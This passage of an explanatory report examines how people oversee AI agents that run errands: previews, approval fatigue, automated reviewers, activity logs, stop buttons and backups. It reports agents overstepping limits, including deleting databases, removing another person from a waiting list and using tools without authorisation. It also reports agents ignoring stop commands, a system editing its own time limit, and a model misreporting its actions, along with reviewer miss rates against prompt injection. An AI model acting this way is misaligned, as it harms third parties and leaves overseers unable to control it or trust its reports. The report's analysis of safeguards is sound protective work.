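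| Trial run | What the action does on a practice copy | Anything the copy lacks, such as other customers |
| Predicted effect | The expected result in everyday terms | Any effect that the software did not foresee |

Most of these previews describe an action only from the operator's side. Yocco's traveller learns who will receive the itinerary, but not whether the new booking takes the last seat on the later flight from someone on standby. Few travellers would expect to be told that. In the gym case, the same gap would have hidden the harm to another member. "Get a place in the pilates class" would have been a fair summary of the agent's plan. A comparison of Bird's bookings before and after would have shown him moving from fourth to third. A trial run on a copy of the system that held only his account would have found nobody to remove. Only a predicted effect such as "this removes another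 member from the waiting list" would have alerted him, and the software could have predicted that only if it recognised that the code was someone else's.

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan et al., 2024) lists what an agent is about to do and what side effects it has as separate things a user needs to know. In one of its examples, an agent fixes a bug and removes an unrelated function in the process. A preview could describe the fix accurately without mentioning the removed function. The paper also lists choosing the right level of detail as an unsolved problem, since users differ in how much they need.

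### What students wanted to see first

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five errands: finding a payment deadline in a folder of documents, emailing a professor, comparing three internship offers, planning two busy days and picking the right file to hand in for a grade. The study used invented documents and a test email account. OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first.

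After each errand, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four errands. Trust was lowest for the email, at 3.10, compared with 3.80 or more for the others. All 20 students remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a new file without mentioning it.

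The researchers call this reaction delegation regret. A person who feels it objects to the agent having acted beyond what they would have authorised, rather than to a mistake. The term fits the unexpected file well but the email less well, because the errand was to draft and send a message, and one student (P18) admitted having told OpenClaw to send it. That student still wanted to check the email first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The student had authorised an email but not its exact text, and a draft would have solved the problem. Some of the unhappiness may also have been about quality, since students rated the email as the least successful of the five results.

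Pochampally and colleagues intended choosing the file for a graded assignment to be the errand with the highest stakes, but it was the one where people least wanted to be asked for approval. The agent only named a file, and the student could check it before handing it in. The researchers infer that people want to be asked when an action is irreversible and other people will see it, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They acknowledge that the study can't separate the causes, because the errands differed in several ways at once and everyone did them in the same order.

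When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. The study did not test whether they would have read either. Their answers may also be weak evidence of what operators want when the harm falls on strangers. A student has a reputation to protect when emailing a professor, who knows who sent a clumsy message. The gym member who lost a place did not know whom to blame, and an operator whom the harmed person cannot identify has much less reason to want a preview.

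### Whether people catch a bad plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how people use previews. The study divided 248 online participants into four groups: one could edit the agent's plan, one could check and correct each action before it ran, one could do both, and one could do neither. All of them worked through six everyday tasks, including a credit card payment, an alarm and a trip to Japan. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result. The tasks ran in a simulation, and the agent used GPT-3.5, now a very old model.

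Bad plans looked trustworthy to participants. At least 90% of the people who saw the unedited plan for booking a television repair said they trusted it to produce the right outcome, even though one step did not match the task. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice," and saw no room for improvement.

Being able to edit the plan helped a few people. One task involved two currency transactions, which the plan combined in a single step. The study's software could carry out only one action per step, so the unedited plan failed to complete the second transaction. Nobody who had to accept the plan unchanged got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. This flaw was specific to the study's software, although a tutorial had explained the format beforehand.

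Editing also made good plans worse. Three of the tasks came with a perfect plan, and average quality fell in all three when people could change it. In the alarm task, 95% of results were correct when the agent worked entirely alone, but only 75% were correct when people could edit the plan and then had to let it run. Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them.

Checking single actions worked somewhat better. On the Japan trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, those who checked each action got the right trip 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who did not. This was the only task where checking clearly improved the result. Across all six tasks, the four groups did about equally well.

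Even so, He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in the planning. This is probably in part because anyone can compare an itinerary's dates and places with the request, whereas judging a plan requires knowing which steps the task needs. The researchers suggest having the agent simulate the whole task first, so that people can see the result before deciding whether to step in. That would help with errands like the trip, but few online shops or booking systems offer a test version.

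Participants who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration. The most confident participants were those who had checked nothing. Participants who knew automatic assistants well were slightly worse at judging whether a result was correct.

### Which actions deserve a question

If people read few previews carefully, an agent has to choose which ones to show. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) tried to sort phone actions by their consequences. They refined their list in workshops with 12 specialists from a large technology company and ended up with ten categories. They found that actions can't simply be divided into reversible and irreversible. Some messaging apps let a sender withdraw a message for only two minutes. Cancelling an order is easy before it ships and laborious afterwards. A reversed action can also leave traces, such as a notification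 that has already gone out. Another category covers whether anyone can tell that an action worked. Someone who uses a phone to turn off the garden watering may learn only from the water bill that it stayed on.

The specialists also added a category for effects on other users. It covers sharing content with them, exposing their data and changing how they see the operator, but not taking something away from them. The list mentions gains and losses of money or property only as effects on the operator, so a designer who followed it closely could still overlook the removed gym member.

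The researchers then had people record actions in common apps that they would not want an agent to perform unsupervised. Trained annotators rated 209 of these recordings. They would have let an agent perform 27% of the actions automatically, wanted to confirm 49%, and wanted to do 24% themselves. Five AI models tried to predict the ratings. The best, a version of GPT-4, was right 58% of the time, compared with 49% for always answering "confirm". The models often overstated the impact of harmless actions. GPT-4, for example, classed clearing a calculator's empty history as significant.

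Newer models would presumably score higher, but people don't always agree on the right answers. When two annotators judged how easily an action could be reversed, they gave the same answer only about 56% of the time. An agent that asks before every irreversible action will therefore seem too cautious to some operators and reckless to others.

### A rule for asking

Whether a question is worth asking depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the operator would not want the action, *L* the loss if it goes ahead anyway, *r* the chance that the operator reads the request and refuses a bad action, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Without a request, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the operator stops a share *r* of the bad actions, so the expected loss falls to (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*, but the operator also pays *c*. Asking is better when the reduction is larger than the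 cost:

*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They are based on a 1% chance that the action is unwanted and a cost of $0.25 per interruption.

| Situation | *r* | *L* | Value of asking | Worth $0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator reads carefully | 0.8 | $200 | $1.60 | Yes |
| The operator mostly clicks through | 0.1 | $200 | $0.20 | No |
| The operator reads carefully but counts only $5 of the loss, because a stranger bears the rest | 0.8 | $5 | $0.04 | No |

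With these figures, a request is worth making only if the operator would catch at least one bad action in eight (*r* = 0.125). Below that rate, dropping the request saves the operator some annoyance but leaves an expected loss of $2 per action, which something else has to reduce. A clearer preview could raise *r*, and a spending limit could lower *L*.

In the stranger's case, the problem is the operator's incentive rather than the operator's attention. The full loss is still $200, and asking would still prevent $1.60 of it on average. But the operator gets only four cents of that benefit for an interruption that costs 25 cents, so a self-interested operator will switch the request off. A provider that decides when to ask by watching which requests its customers tolerate will drop it too. To protect strangers, the provider has to count the whole loss, and probably has to keep some requests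 that customers would rather do without.

The rule doesn't count the harm operators cause by refusing or changing an action that was fine, as He and colleagues' participants did with the alarm. If an operator wrongly refuses 2% of good actions and each refusal costs $10, asking for approval loses about $0.20 per good action on average. That hardly matters for the careful reader in the table, but it cancels the benefit for the one who clicks through. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for a family's errands, so the rule is mainly useful for seeing which quantities a design changes.

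### Approval fatigue

The value of *r* also depends on how many requests came before. When requests become frequent, people tend to approve them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Before AI agents, phone users had already learned to tap through app permission lists, and web users to click past browser security warnings, because these screens blocked what they wanted to do and usually nothing bad happened when they continued.

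The best figures for agents concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which for a long time asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Users rejected whole plans far more often (39%), though many of those rejections may have been about taste rather than danger.

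Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is stronger evidence. While the testers worked on a coding task in a test environment, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

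Testers might be more careful at home, because in the test none of their own files were at risk and the dangerous command had nothing to do with a project they cared about. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and as professionals they were better able than most people to recognise a dangerous command. A non-specialist with family photographs at stake would have more reason to read the request but would be less likely to understand it. With the illustrative figures above, the same request would be worth making at a catch rate of 17% but not at 5%.

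Many programmers avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

As users gain experience with an agent, they seem to stop approving every step and start watching for trouble. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic study of Claude Code, automatic approval rises from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to about 9%, over a similar range of experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these interruptions are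 more frequent when something seems unusual.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, cautions that the product starts with manual approval, so part of the shift may come from people adjusting it to their preferences. People who dislike the agent also tend to leave before their 750th session. The bigger difficulty for non-specialists is that they need to know what trouble looks like to watch for it. Some beginners in Shome and colleagues' study did not notice that the agent had frozen, and an operator who has put the phone away isn't watching.

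### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that allows or refuses an agent's proposed actions in place of the operator. OpenAI released one, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit certain files and run commands without approval. For actions outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website, Codex sends a request to the reviewer. The reviewer allows or refuses the action based on what the user asked for, the security rules and the likely damage.

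OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 Codex actions from its own staff's use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 questions instead of three.

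The reviewer's approval rate of 99% is even higher than that of Claude Code's human users. Approval rates are therefore a poor measure of how well anyone is checking, and the useful figure is how many bad actions a reviewer catches. Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic "overeager" actions, which are invented cases where an agent goes further than its user wanted, for example by deleting data or weakening a security setting. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections in the main categories that OpenAI tested, or 90.2% when deletions and tampering with data were included. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to attacks that weren't serious enough to block. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer, which does not check what happens inside the sandbox, and they do not present it as a guarantee.

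Anthropic's reviewer works similarly. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the decision. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers, and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer should block this because the job might belong to someone else. Bird also asked a question, and his agent cancelled something that belonged to someone else. A reviewer with these rules might well have stopped it, although Anthropic wrote them for software projects.

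In a test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

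Few people do. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six of the commands the reviewer missed, which leaves 110 that got past both.

All these figures come from the companies that sell the agents, and all concern coding. Apollo Research, an outside British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for was less common with the reviewer (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen which mode to work in and another AI model graded the damage.

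Non-specialists are about to depend on the same method. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company notes that its published data are specifically about Claude Code.

### Fewer questions or unseen decisions

An agent can protect its operator better by asking for approval of only the most expensive actions than by asking about everything. Suppose an agent plans 100 actions in a week, each with a 1% chance of being unwanted. Ten of them could cost $200 each and the other 90 only $2 each. If the agent asks about all 100 and the operator's attention slips so that they catch only 5% of the unwanted actions, the questions prevent about $1.09 of expected loss and cost $25 in interruptions. If it asks only about the ten expensive actions and the operator catches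 17% of the unwanted ones, the questions prevent $3.40 and cost $2.50. The exact totals mean little because the amounts are invented and the catch rates come from Anthropic's testers, but in this example asking a tenth of the questions prevents about three times as much loss.

Designers also need a way to tell whether people read the questions that remain. Yocco suggests that users should accept more than 85% of plans without changes. But a high acceptance rate could mean either that the plans are good or that users don't read them, and the careless users in Anthropic's data would easily meet the target. Yocco also suggests a more informative measure, in which testers hide the preview and count how many participants can list the plan's steps ten seconds later.

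When an agent asks fewer questions, the operator does not see most of the decisions. In OpenAI's example, the operator hears about three actions out of 720 and nothing about the 713 that the reviewer allowed. If the reviewer misjudges one of those, the operator can find out only by checking the finished work. An operator who makes no decisions also gets no practice in noticing what the agent tends to do, and that practice apparently allows experienced programmers to interrupt at the right moment.

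It also matters whose losses the reviewer considers. OpenAI describes Auto-review as a protection against serious harm "to the user or organization", which leaves out strangers, and the reviewer may approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. An operator who plainly tells an agent to take someone's place in a queue might therefore get approval more easily than one who only hints at it. Anthropic's default rules cover shared resources and jobs that the agent did not create, which is closer to what the gym member needed.

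Errands are also harder to review than code. In OpenAI's example, 93% of the actions could run in a sandbox because a programmer's agent mostly works on files that nobody else is using. When an agent handles refunds, bookings and messages, most of its useful actions affect other people, so far more of them would need review.

The two methods can be combined, with a reviewer handling routine actions and the operator deciding on the few that are costly, hard to reverse or likely to take something from another person. Anthropic recommends something similar for programmers, advising them to still check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For everyone else, the request would have to state the effect in ordinary words and mention anyone else affected, as in "This will remove another member from the class, and I may not be able to put them back." None of these studies tested such requests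 on non-specialists or measured how many requests a week people would keep reading.

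## Activity records, stopping and undoing

After an operator or an automated reviewer allows an action, the operator still needs to find out what the agent did. Products offer an activity record for this purpose, which either the agent writes or the system around it captures. A record does not prevent damage by itself, but an operator who reads it in time may be able to stop the agent or undo the damage.

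### Summaries, full records and captured evidence

Most operators read only the agent's summary, a short message in everyday language about what it has done. Many products also keep a step-by-step record of the commands the agent sent, the replies it received and its comments along the way. The system can also capture evidence that the agent did not write, such as screenshots. Other companies may hold evidence too, such as a shop's order page or a mailbox's sent folder.

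An agent's activity log can contradict what the browser shows. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates websites, to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket. One participant also wanted garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained two.

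Anyone can check the basket and see that the log was wrong, though finding out why might take a programmer.

| Record | Who produces it | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agent | Quick reading by anyone | It can include actions that failed and omit ones that worked |
| Step-by-step record | The software logs commands and replies; the agent adds comments | Tracing an error to its source | It is long and technical, and the comments may be wrong |
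| Screenshots | The software | Checking the summary against what was on the page | They can miss part of a page, or an action that involved no page |
| The account itself | The shop, bank or email service | Checking the actual result | It usually contains only the operator's side |

Screenshots have gaps as a record of what an agent did, even though they seem like the most trustworthy record for a beginner. Magentic-UI sometimes captured a page before it had loaded, or cited text below the part shown in the screenshot. Andrew Bird's agent cancelled the gym reservation by sending a command directly to the booking system, so there was no page to capture.

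### Why a summary can be false

A language model writes a summary the way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the material it has. It does not check a statement such as "I've added three items" against the basket unless the software makes it do so. It may have mistaken a failed step for a successful one, or the earlier steps may no longer be in its memory. It may also misreport steps it has full information about.

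OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, partly because the model misreported its own actions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model gave false reports about both actions it had performed and actions it had not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

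The other main reason was that the model went beyond its authorised tasks and used outside tools without asking. The two faults are worse together, because an operator who relies on the summary may never find out about the unauthorised work.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but less reliable at explaining how it had done them. The finding comes from OpenAI's own tests, described in a Wall Street Journal interview, and the news reports give no figures, so nobody can use it to estimate how often the agents now on sale write false summaries. OpenAI also caught the problem before release and plans further training to reward the correct behaviour. But its testers could only have recognised a false report by comparing it with other evidence of what the model did, and an operator who just reads the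 summary on a phone doesn't make that comparison.

Explanations of motive are harder to check than reports of actions. After a coding agent deleted the PocketOS database, the company's founder asked it why. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and added, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane presents this as a written confession. The hosting company has published the command, so the deletion is not in doubt. But no independent record can confirm the agent's statement that it had guessed instead of checking, which it produced afterwards in answer to a question.

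Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, warn against relying on such explanations, which they describe as often inaccurate, incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. They consider an agent's account of itself a poor substitute for a reliable record.

An agent can also be wrong about whether an action can be undone. The Replit agent that deleted investor Jason Lemkin's records in July 2025 told him that restoring an earlier version would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data himself. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A less experienced operator might have believed the agent and given up.

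### Finding errors in the full record

An operator could catch a false summary by reading the full record, but few people have time to do so. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 29 minutes, and most people would rather look up the answer themselves.

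Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies on how people check such records. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

The first study gave participants three tasks to run at the same time, since people tend to do something else while they wait for a slow agent. One task was to find how much two adults and two young children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

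Some participants had doubts but did not act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another participant said that if they missed a moment while the agent was running, it was hard to find later.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter ways to present a finished task. A flowchart showed the main steps in order. A cited summary linked its phrases to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with any assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The specification also took the longest to use.

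The flowchart's poor result fits how participants explained their mistakes. Many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A sensible list of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each one properly.

The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new participants. Each judged eight answers, four with Magentic-UI's existing display and four with a new one built around the specification. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The new display marked every requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

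The researchers measured each difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Existing display | New display | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to judge, when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
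| Confidence from 1 to 7, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People caught errors about 41 seconds faster with the new display, but their accuracy hardly changed, with 37 of 48 judgements correct instead of 35. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer good answers.

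Confidence rose most among people who had just accepted a wrong answer, where it did the most harm. The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the new display by hand from the agent's own record, so participants saw a tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as complete. A built-in version might add other mistakes.

With so few participants, these estimates are rough. The interval for the time saved includes zero, so even that benefit is uncertain, and the interval for misplaced confidence barely excludes zero. The study also tested only question answering, not purchases or messages. The participants probably did better than ordinary operators would. They worked in technology and knew they were there to look for mistakes, and many of them redid the task in the browser. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

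### What specialists checked in a fruit fly laboratory

Passi and Singh observed people who knew far more about their subject. Part of the fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks acceptably.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group. The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, and the team at first counted the task as a success. When they reviewed the agent's steps, they found it had used data from a single fly to represent all of them, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically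 right but methodologically wrong".

A small business could make the same mistake with its deliveries. An agent that estimates the average delivery time from one parcel might be right in March and badly wrong in April. Looking at the account would not reveal the problem, because the March figure was correct. Only someone who looked at the method and knew what it should have been would see it.

Ryo also had a faster check for a task in which the agent classified a walking fly's leg movements. He looked at a simple graph of two legs, one in red and one in blue. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the lines did not, he could tell without reading the agent's code that something had already gone wrong.

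Even so, an error could pass the check. The laboratory uses one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. An agent that mixed them up could shift every label by one video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

These were specialists who had built the tests and knew what the data should look like. Such fieldwork can explain how an error escapes notice but not how often it does. Passi and Singh did not study household operators, who lack Ryo's training but know their own affairs. Someone who pays about $90 a month for electricity will notice a bill for $900, just as Ryo would notice two legs moving together. The same person has no similar way to check an unfamiliar job, such as the first tax return an agent prepares for them.

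Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and suggest that beginners may need automatic alerts and simpler summaries. These proposals are untested. The alerts would have to be based on something other than the agent's own account of its actions, or a false account could prevent them.

### What a stop command has to do

When an operator spots a problem in time to stop the agent, the stop command has to reach the agent, halt the work already queued, and leave things in a state the operator knows about. Summer Yue's command failed at the first of these steps.

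Yue is Meta's director of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 her OpenClaw agent lost her instruction to wait for approval before deleting emails. The instruction had worked well on a small practice inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more.

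Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the agent kept issuing commands to throw away old mail, with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She could not stop it from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote of the computer running the agent.

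Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete the emails. The commands in the screenshots moved messages to the trash, where email services usually keep them for a while, so some may have been recoverable.

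Yue could see what the agent was doing much better than most operators can. She was an expert, she was watching, and the agent posted its commands in the chat as it ran them. She understood the problem within a minute or two but still could not stop the agent.

The screenshots do not show why her messages failed. OpenClaw may have held them until the current job finished, or it may have passed them to the model, which continued anyway. Crane's post describes a case of the second kind from December 2025. A user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands.

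A chat message is therefore an unreliable way to stop an agent, even when it arrives. Like a written spending limit, it relies on the model to comply, whereas a block by the payment service does not. A dependable stop button would cut off the agent's access to its tools however the model interpreted the request, and the agent must not be able to change the button. Passi and Singh recall that when the company Sakana AI tested an automated research system in 2024, some experiments ran past their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

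Stopping the model may also leave other work running. A payment request already sent to a bank will probably go through. OpenClaw's heartbeat routine might start the agent again within half an hour if the user stops the current job but leaves the schedule on.

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a traveller to a later flight, and the traveller stops it after it has cancelled the old booking but before it has made the new one. The traveller now has no seat. After any stop, the operator needs to know which actions are complete, which never started and which are half done, and should be able to check this without relying on the agent's summary.

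Muse and Dots run on the provider's computers, so their operators cannot stop them by shutting down their own machine, as they could with an agent running on a Mac mini. They depend on the provider's stop button. If it fails, they can withdraw the agent's access in the settings of their email or bank account. That will not recall anything the agent has already sent, and a beginner would have to know beforehand where to find the setting.

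Even a stop button that works perfectly helps only if someone presses it in time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Passi and Singh argue that such a button is of little use to someone who can't follow the agent's work or judge when to interrupt it. Stopping works best for long, repetitive jobs, where the first few mistakes can serve as a warning. For a single damaging command, the operator has to rely on a block beforehand or a remedy afterwards.

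### Restoring a saved copy

At PocketOS, the remedy was a saved copy. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though some reports give the following day. Crane writes that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when a login problem stopped it. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. It used an access token that PocketOS had created only to manage web addresses but that allowed almost any operation.

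Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. He restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. His customers, mostly car rental firms, could use the software again, but every booking and new account since the backup was missing. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

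The database restored from the old copy was missing recent customers, but the separate payment system still had their records and kept billing them. Restoring a copy returns one system to its state on an earlier date, but doesn't reverse later changes in the systems connected to it.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data. By Monday 27 April it had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

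Crane and Railway disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" for every customer in another location. He doesn't specify which copy saved PocketOS. On either account, the data survived because the agent's command had not destroyed every copy.

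The copy did not help Crane that weekend because nobody could tell him it was usable. The full recovery on Monday restored their records, but it came too late to help them on Saturday.

Another case seems to have ended worse. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and the show could not air.

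Non-specialists benefit from knowing how old a backup is, how far back it goes and whether the agent can delete it. According to Replit's help page *Data recovery*, customers on its Core plan get seven days of history for a live database. If an agent damages some records on the first of the month and nobody notices until the ninth, that history no longer covers the time before the damage.

### Delaying the action

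Software can also delay an action. For example, a deletion can look complete to the operator while the data remain in storage for a set time, and the operator can cancel the deletion until that time ends.

Railway already gave people who deleted volumes on its website 48 hours to change their minds. But commands sent directly by other programs took effect at once, and the agent sent one of these. The gym's booking system had the same weakness. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including deletions of backups. Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

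A delay before permanent deletion helps only if it is long enough for someone to notice the mistake and cancel. Suppose an agent deletes a small firm's customer list at 5 pm on a Friday. With a 48-hour delay, the list disappears permanently at 5 pm on Sunday. If the owner checks on Saturday morning, she has more than a day to cancel the deletion. If she returns at 9 am on Monday, she is 16 hours too late. A 72-hour delay or an immediate warning to her phone would have given her time to cancel.

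A delay suits deletions because people seldom need something to be gone at once. It suits a taxi booking much less well.

### Making up for the action

Some actions cannot be undone or cancelled, and the operator can only offset them with a further action, such as a refund or an apology.

Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent charges a customer $80 twice for the same mixer, and the shop refunds the second $80. If the extra charge overdrew the customer's bank account and led to a $30 fee, the customer is still $30 worse off, so the full remedy costs $110. The shop will not know about the fee unless the customer reports it, and nobody compensates the customer for the time that takes. When the operator is the buyer, returning the goods may undo a mistaken purchase, and in some places the law gives buyers a right to cancel.

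Compensation works well when the loss is money and both sides agree on the amount. Unlike restoring a backup, it depends on the other person's cooperation. An operator whose agent has overpaid a stranger can ask for the money back, but the stranger may refuse.

### Messages and places in a queue

None of these remedies can undo a sent message. If the shop's agent emails a customer and wrongly accuses her of fraud, the shop can restore its own mailbox to the previous day, but she still has her copy. A ten-minute delay before sending would help only if an employee read the draft in that time. An apology may soften the insult, but she has still read the accusation and may have forwarded it to a friend or posted it in a review.

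A lost place in a queue is even harder to give back, because other people move up. Restoring the gym's waiting list from a saved copy would undo every later change, including the entries of members who had joined since. The booking software could have held a cancelled place for an hour and notified the member, but the cancellation took effect immediately. A free class next month would be some compensation, but not for a member who wanted this particular class.

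Returning the place later could also harm a second person. If the next person on the list has already taken the spot and arranged childcare, the gym can make room for the removed member only by taking the spot from that person, who did nothing wrong. Bird's agent could not put the member back even straight away, and Bird did not know whom to apologise to.

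## Letting affected people identify and reach the operator

The gym member who lost a place knew even less than Andrew Bird did. To complain to Bird, the member would have needed to know that an agent had cancelled the booking, that it was working for Bird, and how to reach him. Without all three facts, the member could complain only to the gym, if at all. An operator whose agent reported less candidly than Bird's might never learn of the harm.

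The information needed to identify an agent's operator often exists, but different parties hold different parts of it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the person or website harmed can see what the agent did and which accounts or network addresses it used. The company that hosts the agent's language model has records linked to a customer's account, but it can't see what the agent did elsewhere. When someone complains, the company has no quick way to find the right session among the many it runs at the same time.

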